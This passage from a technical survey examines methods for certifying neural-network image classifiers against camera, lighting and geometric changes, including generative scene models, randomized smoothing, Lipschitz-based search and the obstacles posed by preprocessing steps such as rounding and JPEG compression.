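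This guarantee depends on an ideal camera, a runway made of two clean lines and an image without noise. The researchers acknowledge that real image formation may not fit a piecewise-linear model and that their method can't yet handle noise. The division by depth still takes place, but in the conversion from metres to image coordinates, which is outside the verified network.

### Learned image generators

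Many scenes are too complicated to describe with a few lines. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to generate the images instead. Their controller steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two latent variables for other differences, such as which part of a centre-line dash is visible. It outputs an 8-by-16-pixel image. Placing the generator in front of the controller reduces the verifier's input from 128 pixels to four numbers.

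The researchers first trained a convolutional generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, covering 200 metres of one runway. Most verifiers could not handle this network, so the researchers trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate it. They then divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the range of steering commands for each.

The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large set of starting states. The exceptions include states where the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, probably with no time to turn. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

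All of this holds only for images that the generator can produce. To measure how well these images represent the training data, Katz and colleagues used a verification method to find the closest generated image for each training image. Even the worst match for the chosen generator differed from its training image only by a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line. This evidence is useful, but it covers only simulated images that the generator had learned from, and most of those have no exact match.

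After seeing their first results, the researchers also narrowed the guarantee by restricting both latent variables to the range from −0.8 to 0.8. The generator had often produced flawed images when either variable was near −1 or 1. The researchers report that the restriction did not significantly worsen the match with the training images.

The generator was trained on images that had already been cropped, converted to grayscale, shrunk and adjusted to an average brightness of 0.5, so it produces network inputs directly. The proof therefore does not cover the preprocessing code that runs on the aircraft.

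Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) also use a learned representation of three-dimensional changes. Durand and colleagues describe the method as adding an encoder to the network and verifying properties in the encoder's compressed space. This is very efficient, but the guarantee applies to the modified network and depends on how well regions of the compressed space match real changes in the scene.

### Bounds on rendered scenes

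Gaussian splatting, a technique from computer graphics, models the scene in more detail, as many coloured, partly transparent blobs that software fits to photographs. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes sound bounds on every pixel for a whole range of camera poses.

The renderer moves each blob into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, computes its opacity at each pixel and blends the colours from front to back. Existing linear relaxations can bound most of these steps, but two need new methods.

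The first is inverting the matrix that describes a blob's shape. The usual formula divides by a number that can come close to zero. Li and colleagues instead approximate the inverse with a Taylor series around a fixed matrix and add a bound on the remainder. The series consists mostly of additions and multiplications. In their example, this reduces the width of the bounds from 1.22 to 0.70, while random sampling gives a width of 0.66.

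The other is sorting the blobs by distance. When the camera moves, two blobs can change places, and a bound on the sorted list may count both as the front one. The researchers replace sorting with a comparison of every pair:

colour = Σᵢ cᵢaᵢ · Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ·[dⱼ < dᵢ])

Here c is a blob's colour, a its opacity at the pixel and d its distance. The bracket is 1 if blob j is in front of blob i and 0 otherwise. For fixed inputs, this gives the same colour as sorting. In an example with three blobs, the upper bound on a red value falls from 0.653 to 0.575, and the largest value found by sampling is 0.574.

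Whole scenes are much harder. The next table compares the average gap between the upper and lower bounds with the gap from random sampling. The gap combines the three colour channels, so a pixel that could be anything from black to white has a gap of 1.73.

| Scene | Camera change | Proven gap | Sampled gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 0.1 units in any direction | 0.85 | 0.31 | 45 min |
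| Airport | 0.06° about one axis | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 min |
| Garden | 0.05 units along one axis | 1.10 | 0.08 | 5 min |
| Tree stump | 0.002 units in any direction | 0.12 | 0.01 | 10 min |

Sampling can miss extreme values, so the true gaps lie between the two columns. The garden's bounds still look too loose to be useful, because a classifier would have to give the same answer for almost any colours. Splitting the pose range into more pieces narrows the gap only slowly. For one scene with pine trees, going from 100 to 200 pieces reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

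Long, thin blobs cause much of the looseness in the bounds. In one case, the entries of a matrix were known to within 0.004, but an entry in its inverse could lie anywhere between 38 and 52. Fitting the scene again with a penalty on thin blobs made the bounds much tighter. The choice of scene model therefore affects what a verifier can prove about the same place.

The scene itself can also be an input. Li and colleagues computed bounds for trees that change colour, become more transparent or move by a metre. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, passes such bounds to neural networks that classify images or estimate poses. The aim is to find the camera poses and scenes for which a network reliably gives correct answers.

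Li and colleagues prove that their bounds contain every image the renderer can produce for the given scenes and poses. The guarantee therefore depends on the renderer and the fitted blobs, and the proof doesn't cover how closely either resembles the real place.

### The proof covers a model of the scene

All these methods prove properties of a model of the camera's images, so a correct proof could give engineers false confidence if the model doesn't match what the deployed camera records. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established method describes mathematically the wide range of real images a system might encounter.

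Santa Cruz and Shoukry reply that the laws of perspective are known independently of any training data. They criticize learned models because developers have tested them only on samples, and they argue for using geometric models in verification even when the system relies on a neural network. Their argument is convincing for where a runway line appears in an image, but it doesn't extend to shadows, rain or worn paint, which their model leaves out.

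Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as strong as the generator, and they try to measure the generator's quality. They also plan to combine the generator with pixel noise, which would cover real images that lie close to a generated one. Extending the guarantee to the real runway would still require showing that every relevant image lies that close, which a sample of images can support only statistically.

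Durand and colleagues avoid part of the problem by starting from a real photograph, so the textures and lighting are real and they model only the change of viewpoint. However, they assume a largely flat scene in which no object hides another as the camera moves, and each proof applies only to camera poses near that of the original photograph. These assumptions are easier to check than the quality of a generator, because an engineer can measure a camera's focal length or survey a runway.

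Engineers can compare a renderer's output with new photographs of the scene. *PRIMU* (2025) calls the mismatch "rendering error" and trains a model to predict it for each pixel. These predictions can show where a scene model is unreliable, but a verifier can't use them as sound bounds on the error, because the real error may be larger than predicted.

If it were proven that no real pixel differs from the modelled one by more than δ, the verifier could account for the mismatch by adding noise of size δ after the camera model, as it can for two slightly different preprocessing programs. But if a white runway marking appears one pixel away from where the model places it, some pixels change from black to white, so δ has to be close to 1 even though the two images look almost the same. Small displacements of individual pixels, like those in the vector-field experiments, would describe this kind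 of error better.

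## Certificates that treat transformation and network as a black box

Every method described so far needs formulas that a verifier can bound, for both the preprocessing and the network. A black-box method only needs to run the system on transformed images and compute a certificate from the outputs, so the resizing code, the image decoder and a network with hundreds of millions of parameters can all stay as they are in deployment.

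Testing a network on a finite set of transformed images alone proves nothing about the images in between. Randomized smoothing addresses this by certifying a smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, instead of the original network. Global optimization certifies the original network but relies on a Lipschitz constant to bound how much its output can change between tested images.

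### A vote over random brightness shifts

Randomized smoothing usually adds noise to the pixels. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev add it to the transformation parameter instead. The system draws many parameter values from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, transforms the image by each one, and returns the class the network predicts most often across the resulting copies.

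Let p be a lower limit on the probability of the winning class and q an upper limit on the probability of any other class. The winner then stays the same for every change of the parameter by up to

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose the network classifies 9,500 of 10,000 copies of an image as a stop sign after random brightness shifts with σ = 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that classification is at least 0.94, so all other classes together have at most 0.06. Since Φ⁻¹(0.94) is 1.555 and Φ⁻¹(0.06) is −1.555, the certified range is 0.05 × 3.11, or about 0.155. The vote stays "stop sign" for any brightness shift of up to 39 camera steps in either direction.

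The formula describes the least favourable network that fits the evidence. This network would output "stop sign" for every total shift below 0.155 and another label above it, so that exactly 94% of the bell curve falls in the "stop sign" region. If the scene brightens by 0.1, the curve moves right and 71% of it remains below 0.155. If the scene brightens by 0.155, the share falls to 50% and the vote can change.

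The range grows slowly with the number of copies. If all 10,000 copies agree, the range is 3.2σ, while reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 copies that all agree. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, unlike the amount of computation needed for parameter splitting.

Under the definition by Li and colleagues in *SoK*, the 99.9% confidence applies to images that are not robust. Among 10,000 such images, the verifier would wrongly certify at most 10 on average.

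The certificate also applies to a vote over infinitely many copies, while the deployed system can use only finitely many. In the example, the least favourable network keeps only 52% of the votes at a shift of 0.15. A vote of 1,000 copies would give the wrong answer about 8% of the time, even though the shift is within the certified range. A system can reduce this risk by declining to answer when the vote is close.

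### Why two transformations have to equal one

The image that reaches the system may already have been changed by an unknown amount γ. The vote then changes it again by a random amount β. The theorem assumes that these two changes are equivalent to changing the original image once by β + γ, so the bell curve moves by γ and keeps its shape. Transformations with this property are called composable.

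Brightness shifts are composable as long as nothing clips the values. If a pixel of 0.9 brightens by 0.2 and the camera clips it to 1, darkening it by 0.2 gives 0.8 instead of 0.9. The brightness certificate therefore does not strictly cover overexposed photographs.

Rotation fails to compose for three reasons, and interpolation is the most basic. Shifting a row of five pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 by half a pixel with linear interpolation gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Shifting it back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, because each shift averages neighbouring pixels and blurs the row. Rotating a photograph by 5 degrees and back blurs it in the same way.

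Rotating a square image by 30 degrees moves about 15% of its area out of the frame. That content is lost, and rotating the image back leaves the padding colour in its place. An engineer can avoid this by blackening everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, since rotation maps that circle onto itself.

Rounding to 8 bits between the two rotations changes each value by up to half a rounding step. The change is invisible, but over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image it can add up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.76.

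The failure also affects what a system can certify at runtime. With pixel noise, a certificate around the received image is enough, because if the original lies within the certified radius, both images get the same answer. With rotation, even if the received image is robust to every further rotation, that guarantees nothing about the original, because no further rotation restores it exactly.

### Adding a second vote to absorb the error

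Fischer and colleagues repair the argument by measuring the error as the ℓ2 distance between an image rotated twice, by a random angle β and an unknown angle γ, and the same image rotated once by β + γ. If this error never exceeds E, a classifier that gives the same answer for all images within E of each other gives both versions the same answer, so the theorem applies again.

Ordinary smoothing with pixel noise can supply such a classifier. The complete system has two levels:

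1. It rotates the received image by many random angles.
2. For each rotated copy, it classifies many versions with random pixel noise and checks that the inner vote is stable within a distance of E.
3. It takes the majority over the angles.

The costs multiply. With 1,000 angles and 1,000 noisy versions of each, one answer takes a million runs of the network.

A value of E that holds for every angle is hard to compute and would be large, so the method uses one that holds with high probability. If this value can fail with probability ρ, the method subtracts ρ from p and adds it to q. With σ = 10 degrees, p = 0.94 and q = 0.06, the certified range is 15.5 degrees for ρ = 0 and 14.7 degrees for ρ = 0.01.

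How the researchers obtain E determines what the certificate means:

- **From a test image.** Since the original is available, the researchers can sample random angles β and use interval bounds to cover every γ. This gives the tightest E, but it only measures robustness on the test set.
- **From the training data.** One value of E covers most images. For a new image from the same source, the guarantee then holds with an estimated probability, and the system can use it while running.
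- **From the received image.** The system computes E for each image it receives, without relying on training data. This is the strongest guarantee and the most expensive.

To compute E from the received image, the system has to reconstruct every original that could have produced it. Each received pixel is a weighted average of four original ones. In the earlier example of a 5-degree rotation, the nearest original pixel has a weight of 0.479 and the other three have a combined weight of 0.52. If the received value is 0.9, the nearest pixel must be at least 0.79, because none of the others can exceed 1, but if it is 0.5, the nearest pixel could be anything from 0 to 1. The algorithm computes such an interval for every pixel, then narrows it using the intervals of neighbouring pixels.

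The researchers report certified robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees for 50% of inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. At the time, deterministic methods for certifying robustness to rotation did not scale to networks and images of this size.

### TSS chooses the noise to suit the transformation

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) divides transformations into two categories. A transformation is resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter value. This is weaker than Fischer and colleagues' condition, because the new parameter doesn't have to be the sum of the original two. For example, brightening a pixel x by 0.1 and then multiplying by 1.2 gives 1.2x + 0.12, which is still a change of brightness and contrast, but with a brightness parameter of 0.12 instead of 0.1. *TSS* also counts translation and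 Gaussian blur as resolvable. Translation meets the definition exactly for whole-pixel shifts if no part of the image leaves the frame.

For resolvable transformations, TSS smooths over the transformation parameter itself and adapts the noise to it. Gaussian blur shows why this helps. Two blurs in a row equal a single blur whose variance is the sum of the two, and a variance can't be negative. A bell curve extends to negative values, but an exponential distribution doesn't. If the random variance has mean m and the winning class has a probability of at least p, the vote is stable for every added variance up to

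m·ln(1 / (2(1 − p)))

With m = 4 and p = 0.94, this is 8.48, which corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of 2.9 pixels. Li and colleagues find that exponential noise works better than Gaussian noise for this transformation.

TSS classifies rotation and scaling, which involve interpolation, as differentially resolvable. For rotation, it covers the range of angles with ℓ2 balls around images rotated by selected angles. Suppose a photograph changes by an ℓ2 distance of at most 40 per degree of rotation, and TSS selects an angle every 0.01 degrees. Every rotated image then lies within 0.2 of a selected one. If a smoothed classifier is correct at all 6,001 selected angles between −30 and 30 degrees, each time with a certified radius above 0.2, the certificate covers the whole range. Each of the 6,001 certificates needs a stricter confidence level because their error probabilities can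 add up.

The distance between neighbouring images needs a proven upper bound. TSS computes this bound by sampling more angles between the selected ones and using a Lipschitz constant to cover the remaining gaps. The constant depends only on the rotated image, so the size of the network doesn't affect it. An error in the constant would still invalidate the certificate, as it would for DeepG.

TSS certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Its classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 46.2%, so TSS certified about two thirds of the images that the classifier labeled correctly. The 50% that Fischer and colleagues reported is not comparable because it was measured on Restricted ImageNet, which is an easier task. One drawback of TSS is its low ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues give 74.4% for a standard ImageNet classifier, although random brightness changes of up to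 40% reduce its accuracy to 21.8%.

### GSmooth imitates the transformation with a network

Some transformations have no convenient formula for the interpolation error. GSmooth (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains an image-to-image network to imitate the transformation and applies smoothing to this surrogate. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) states that GSmooth needs access to all parameters, so it is less of a black box than TSS.

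As with the imitated blur in the wildfire detector, a certificate for the surrogate covers the real transformation only if it includes a proven bound on the surrogate's error.

Wang and colleagues collected certified accuracies from earlier papers. DistSPT is Fischer and colleagues' method with E computed from test or training images.

| Task | DistSPT | TSS | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 50° | 82% | 97.4% | 95.7% |
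| MNIST, scaling 30% | – | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 37% | 70.6% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 30° | 22% | 63.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 30% | – | 58.8% | 54.3% |

TSS is ahead in every row, but the methods used different networks and training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the certification method. GSmooth's advantage would be on transformations that TSS can't analyze, which don't include rotation or scaling.

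### Smoothing over camera motion needs scene data

Hu and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to camera motion. The random parameter is a change in the camera's position or orientation, and the vote covers images from many nearby poses.

If the camera only turns, a homography is enough to produce these images. If it changes position, the software needs the distance to every visible surface and the colour of surfaces hidden in the original view. A dense, coloured point cloud of the scene can provide both. A depth measurement from a single viewpoint provides the distances but leaves gaps behind nearby objects.

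With a full scene model, camera movements along one axis compose exactly, because the renderer computes each view directly from the scene instead of transforming an earlier image. But a deployed system starts from the image its camera has recorded. To hold the vote, it has to generate the neighbouring views itself, which requires the scene data and the camera's position relative to the scene at run time. Researchers measuring robustness offline can use a prepared scene and avoid this problem.

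Durand and colleagues describe earlier approaches to such perturbations as "incomplete statistical verification" and offer their homography bounds as a formal alternative. Those bounds need no scene data beyond the assumed plane.

### GeoRobust searches for the worst transformation

A second kind of black-box method leaves the classifier as it is and searches for the transformation that comes closest to changing the label. GeoRobust, a tool by Wang and colleagues, minimizes the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the smallest margin over the whole parameter range is positive, no transformation in that range changes the label.

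GeoRobust uses DIRECT, an existing search algorithm that evaluates the margin at the centre of the parameter range, divides the range into three equal parts along each dimension and evaluates the new centres. It then selects the parts most likely to contain the minimum and divides those again. Large parts remain candidates because they could contain a low value that the search has not yet found. GeoRobust selects more parts per round than DIRECT, since a graphics processor can evaluate many images at once.

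GeoRobust works well as a search method. One test combined rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling of up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in both directions, on a ResNet-50 with 74% accuracy on ImageNet. GeoRobust found 46% of images robust, using an average of 1,295 evaluations and 4.5 seconds per image. A grid search with 100,000 evaluations also gave 46% but took 251 seconds. The tests also covered 18 ImageNet classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, none of which took much more than 11 seconds per image.

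However, the combined transformation is not quite the stated one, because the printed formula multiplies the cosines by the scale factor but not the sines. A nominal rotation of 20 degrees with a scale factor of 0.9 is therefore a rotation of 22 degrees with a factor of 0.91. A true 20-degree rotation with a factor of 1.1 also lies outside the range the formula covers.

### An estimated constant is not a proven one

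To prove robustness, GeoRobust would need a Lipschitz constant for the margin. Wang and colleagues instead use the steepest slope between the points they have evaluated. They take the lowest margin found and subtract this slope times a measure of the size of the part of the search space around the point where it occurs. If the result is positive, they count the image as verified.

Suppose the angle ranges from −30 to 30 degrees, and the margins at −20, 0 and 20 degrees are 1.9, 2.0 and 1.8. The steepest observed slope is 0.2 over 20 degrees, or 0.01 per degree. The lowest of these margins, 1.8, is at the centre of an interval that extends 10 degrees to each side, so the estimated lower bound is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. But the margin could still fall to −0.5 at 8 degrees and rise again before 20 without affecting any of the three evaluations. GeoRobust normally continues well beyond three evaluations,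 but the same error remains possible between any two evaluated points.

The search provably finds the true minimum eventually if the margin has a Lipschitz constant. The proof doesn't provide a stopping rule, because the number of rounds depends on that unknown constant. If the margin can change by up to 100 over the full range of a parameter and the required precision is 0.1, the theorem's bound is 1,000 rounds for one parameter and a billion for three.

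Undetected errors are probably rare in the tests with one parameter. GeoRobust stopped dividing after five levels, which leaves 3⁵ = 243 parts. It used 244 evaluations on average, so it examined almost the whole grid, in steps of about 0.25 degrees over 30 degrees in each direction. With four parameters, 1,295 evaluations correspond to a grid with only six values per parameter.

Wang and colleagues also ran GeoRobust on the networks trained for TSS. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, it verified 74.8% of images, compared with 70.6% for TSS. A grid search also found no error on 74.8% of images, and its results matched GeoRobust's on the other four tasks. This agreement shows that GeoRobust's search is effective, but it can't confirm the lower bounds, because a method that declared every image robust unless it found an error would match the grid search too. The comparison with TSS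 also involves two different classifiers, since TSS certifies the vote and GeoRobust examines a single run of the network.

A valid constant would fix the problem but is hard to obtain. DeepG needs a constant only for the pixel values, which the interpolation formula provides. GeoRobust would need one for the whole network, and computing the smallest such constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers is easy but usually gives a huge number. For example, ten layers that can each triple a difference give a factor of 59,049.

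The black box must also be continuous. If the preprocessing rounds pixels to whole numbers, its output jumps, and no finite Lipschitz constant exists. Smoothing doesn't require continuity, because its theorem holds for any network and any preprocessing applied after the random transformation.

### Hölder optimization and the charge of unsoundness

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) reduces the search over several parameters to a search over one. Its method, H²V, searches along a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through the whole parameter space, so that every combination of parameters corresponds to a position on the line.

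This changes how fast the margin can vary. In two dimensions, 10,000 equal pieces of the curve fill a grid of 100 by 100 cells. A step of 1/10,000 along the curve can therefore move a parameter by 1/100 of its range. No Lipschitz constant fits this behaviour, but a Hölder constant H does. With d parameters, it limits the change in the margin between two positions s and t to

H·|s − t|^(1/d)

The curve makes the search easier to organize, but extra parameters still add computation because the pieces must be much shorter to keep the cells equally small.

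H²V estimates H during the search and refines it as new values arrive. Zhang and colleagues report results on ImageNet for networks from ResNet-34 to ResNet-152 and for vision transformers. They also apply the method to video classifiers and describe this as the first robustness validation of large networks against geometric changes over long sequences of frames.

Cohen and colleagues, who developed Super-DeepG, mention "unsound methods" for geometric robustness and cite only this paper. They do not cite GeoRobust. They also rule out randomized smoothing because they need a deterministic guarantee for runway detection.

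The charge holds for H²V in general use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search could in theory settle on a local minimum and report a false property as true. They also prove the method sound under certain conditions, so the charge doesn't hold for runs that meet them. For other runs, they use heuristics to reduce the risk. They found no incorrect results on a large set of problems from the verification competition and SoundnessBench, a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. This is good evidence that errors are uncommon on such problems, though it can't exclude an error on a new network.

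The same criticism applies to GeoRobust, because its lower bound depends on a slope that nobody has proved to be large enough. "Verified" in its results is therefore best read as "a thorough search found no counterexample".

### Which classifier the guarantee covers, and at what cost

The methods differ in what an engineer has to deploy. A smoothing certificate applies to a classifier that runs the network on many randomly perturbed copies of each image, so it does not cover a system that runs the network once per image.

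| Method | Classifier covered | Basis of the guarantee | Network runs per answer in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds (DeepG, Super-DeepG) | Original network | Proven limit on how fast pixels change | One |
| Smoothing over brightness or blur | Vote | Random sampling, with a chosen error probability | Many |
| Fischer and colleagues' method for rotation | Vote on two levels | Random sampling and a probable limit on the interpolation error | Number of angles times number of noisy versions |
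| TSS for rotation | Vote | Random sampling and a proven limit on image distances | Many |
| GeoRobust, and H²V outside its soundness conditions | Original network | Estimated limit on how fast the margin changes | One |

Computing a certificate also takes time. Wang and colleagues report that TSS takes 17.7 seconds per image on MNIST and about 20 minutes on ImageNet, while GeoRobust with one parameter takes 0.18 and 2.4 seconds, respectively. Engineers can compute certificates before deployment if they only want to know how robust the classifier is on test images.

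Certifying each new image is more demanding. Fischer and colleagues point out that the deterministic methods for geometric changes start from the unchanged photograph. These methods can show that a test image keeps its label under every rotation of up to 10 degrees, but not that an image from a tilted camera has the same label as the upright one would have had, because the system never receives the upright one. Of the methods for rotation in the table, only Fischer and colleagues' is designed to certify images that arrive already rotated, and it needs the most network runs per image.

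## Preprocessing steps that resist sound encoding

Black-box certificates need no formula for the preprocessing, but they apply to a vote over many copies or depend on an estimated constant. A deterministic proof about the original network needs a sound rule for every step in the composed graph. Several ordinary steps in image and sound processing make this difficult, for three different reasons:

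- **Impossible to encode.** Nobody outside the manufacturer knows what the step computes, so there is nothing to bound.
- **Encodable but loose.** A sound bound exists, but it includes so many impossible network inputs that proofs often fail.
- **Encodable but too costly or unsupported.** An exact description exists, but it needs too many variables or network runs, or operators that verifiers don't accept.

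| Step | Obstacle | Verdict | Best known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | Jumps between whole numbers | Loose with linear bounds, costly with integer variables | Short parameter intervals, so that most pixels stay constant |
| Nearest-neighbour rotation | Jumps between source pixels | Costly | Test every distinct image |
| JPEG compression | Rounded frequency coefficients | Loose | Start from the compressed file |
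| Per-image standardization | Division by a number computed from the same pixels | Loose | Use fixed statistics instead |
| Gamma correction | Unknown exponent, steep slope near black | Loose near black | Fix the photograph and vary only the exponent |
| Median filter | Unknown order of the pixels | Costly | Minimum and maximum operations |
| Histogram equalization | Output depends on each pixel's rank | Loose | Limits read from the histogram |
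| Crop chosen by a detector | Crop depends on the image | Costly and often unsupported | Verify every crop the detector can choose |
| Speech features | Squares and logarithms | Loose | Linear bounds for both |
| Undisclosed camera processing | Unknown function | Impossible | Start from the camera's output or from sensor data |

### Rounding to 8 bits

A verifier can treat 8-bit input pixels as real numbers, because a proof for every real value from 126 to 130 also covers the five whole numbers in that range. However, image software often rounds pixel values to whole numbers again during preprocessing, after resizing or brightening an image. A model that omits this rounding computes slightly different network inputs from the deployed system, so its proofs may not hold for that system.

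A rounded value is never more than half a step from the original:

z − 0.5 ≤ round(z) ≤ z + 0.5

This linear relaxation is sound, but it no longer restricts pixel values to integers. For z = 102.4 it allows every value from 101.9 to 102.9, while the software always returns 102. In effect, it adds independent noise of up to half a camera step to every pixel. A brightness query that had one unknown then has 150,529 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

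Interval bounds are better than the linear relaxation when z varies only a little. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounding both ends of an interval gives the exact range. If z lies between 102.6 and 103.3, for example, the result is always 103. Parameter splitting is therefore useful, because if each brightness interval changes the pixel values by only a hundredth of a camera step, about 1% of the pixels cross a rounding boundary and the verifier can treat the rest as constants. With the linear relaxation alone, the half-step noise remains no matter how short the intervals are.

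An exact encoding of rounding introduces an integer variable n and requires z − 0.5 ≤ n ≤ z + 0.5. At exact halves this allows both neighbouring integers, which is harmless. Mixed-integer solvers accept the constraint directly, but the number of variables makes the problem difficult. If each pixel of a 32 by 32 image can round to two values, there are up to 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations.

Networks that compute in low-precision integers also round between their layers. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Rus and colleagues, 2022) points out that a network verified in floating point can become vulnerable when it is converted to integers. It presents a complete verification procedure for quantized networks that runs entirely on graphics processors. *QVIP* (2022) verifies such networks with integer linear programming and defines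 the property over integer inputs, with an integer radius.

### Rounding as a design choice

Rounding is much easier to encode exactly for some networks, such as those whose activations are all 0 or 1. Jia and Rinard (2020) verify such networks in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. The first layer rounds each pixel to a multiple of a step size s. A SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula can be true, then analyzes the rounding together with the rest of the network.

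The solver requires true-or-false variables, so the encoding represents each rounded pixel as a row of them. If noise lets a pixel take any whole value from 126 to 130, four variables are enough. The value is 126 plus the number of true variables. Extra clauses require the true ones to come first, so 128 can only be "true, true, false, false".

The number of variables depends on the step size. With steps as small as a camera's and a noise radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-gray pixel needs about 153 variables. For robust training, Jia and Rinard set the step to twice the noise radius. The noise then spans one step, so a pixel generally has two possible values and needs one variable. At a radius of 0.3, the network's input has only three gray levels. They report that the step sizes they tried did not noticeably affect test accuracy.

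The table compares their larger network with a real-valued network of the same architecture that other researchers had verified with mixed-integer programming.

| Task and noise | Binarized: accuracy / certified | Time per image | Real-valued: accuracy / certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.5% / 91.7% | 0.11 s | 99.0% / 95.6% | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.4% / 77.6% | 0.12 s | 97.5% / 59.6% | 204 s |
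| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.4% / 30.5% | 0.18 s | 61.4% / 41.4% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.0% / 22.6% | 0.18 s | 42.8% / 19.8% | 422 s |

The real-valued results cover only the first 1,000 test images, and verification timed out on up to 24% of them. The binarized network had no timeouts. It is faster mainly because of its binary activations, but its ordinary accuracy is lower, especially on CIFAR-10.

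When a network has few inputs, rounding them can leave so few possible combinations that each can be checked directly, without a verifier. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks approximate a large table of scores. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) adds a layer that rounds each measurement to the nearest value in the table before it reaches the network. The five measurements have 32, 41, 41, 4 and 4 possible values, so the network can receive only 860,672 combinations.

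Running their larger network on all of these took 0.87 seconds, and the outputs can be used to check any number of properties that relate inputs to outputs. The verifier ReluVal took 171 seconds to check a single property, φ9. If the runs use the deployed software, the result also accounts for all floating-point effects. The added layer slows the network by about 2%.

The result for φ9 alone needs a correction. Jia and Rinard checked 60 grid points, apparently those inside the property's limits. But a measurement inside the limits can round to a grid point outside them. For example, the angle to the intruder may be as low as −0.4, and anything below −0.393 rounds to −0.471. By their definition, the check must include these points, which brings the total to at least 90. The check of the full grid includes them all.

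This method depends on having few measurements. Even if each pixel of a 28 by 28 digit image could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs.

### Every image a nearest-neighbour rotation can produce

Nearest-neighbour sampling rounds positions instead of pixel values, so rotating a photograph through a range of angles produces only finitely many images.

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduces VeriVis, a tool that tests every such image. During a rotation, each pixel moves along a circle around the image centre, and its rounded position changes only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns. VeriVis computes the angle of every crossing, sorts the angles and runs the network once for each distinct image. It needs no access to the network's internals, so the researchers could also apply it to commercial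 services such as Google's vision API.

The VeriVis evaluation covered 15 vision systems and 12 kinds of image change. On average, VeriVis verified the property for 31.7% of the test images, and it found thousands of violations across the systems. Each guarantee applies to one fixed photograph without pixel noise.

For a 299 by 299 image and rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction, Pei and colleagues give a limit of 95,496 angles. That seems too low, because counting the crossings directly, with coinciding ones counted once, gives about 220,000. The printed formula for the angle between positions (i, j) and (i′, j′) also has ij + i′j′ where it should have ii′ + jj′. An engineer should recompute the list of angles before relying on it, because a missing angle could hide a counterexample. The longer list is still practical, since 220,000 runs take less than four minutes at 1,000 images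 per second.

Changes with several parameters are harder. For shear in two directions, the limit that Pei and colleagues derive grows with the cube of the number of pixels and is about 7 × 10¹⁴ for this image size.

Balunović and colleagues note that the set of images is uncountable with bilinear interpolation. If the software rounds the interpolated values to 8 bits, the set becomes finite again, but it can be very large. For example, if each of 150,528 values passes through 60 camera steps as the angle varies, there can be about 9 million different images.

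### JPEG compression

Many images reach a classifier after lossy compression. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) writes such a system as f(C(x)), where C is the compression, and notes that social media, messaging and cloud services routinely compress images before inference. *Robust Spatial-spread Deep Neural Image Watermarking* (2020) lists the main steps of JPEG:

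1. Convert red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Halve the resolution of the colour channels in each direction.
3. Divide each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
4. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which describes each block by 64 coefficients, from the average brightness to fine patterns.
5. Divide each coefficient by an entry in a quantization table.
6. Round the results to whole numbers.

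The file then stores these numbers without further loss. Everything before the rounding is linear and combines into a single linear map, which *Deep Residual Learning in the JPEG Transform Domain* (2018) builds on. Decoding is also linear until the software clips and rounds the final pixels. The rounding in step 6 is therefore the main obstacle.

JPEG's rounding errors are much larger than those of rounding a pixel. If a coefficient is 37 and its table entry is 10, the encoder divides 37 by 10 and rounds the result to 4, which decodes to 40. An entry of 10 allows errors of up to 5. The entries are usually larger for fine patterns because the eye is less sensitive to errors there, as *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) explains.

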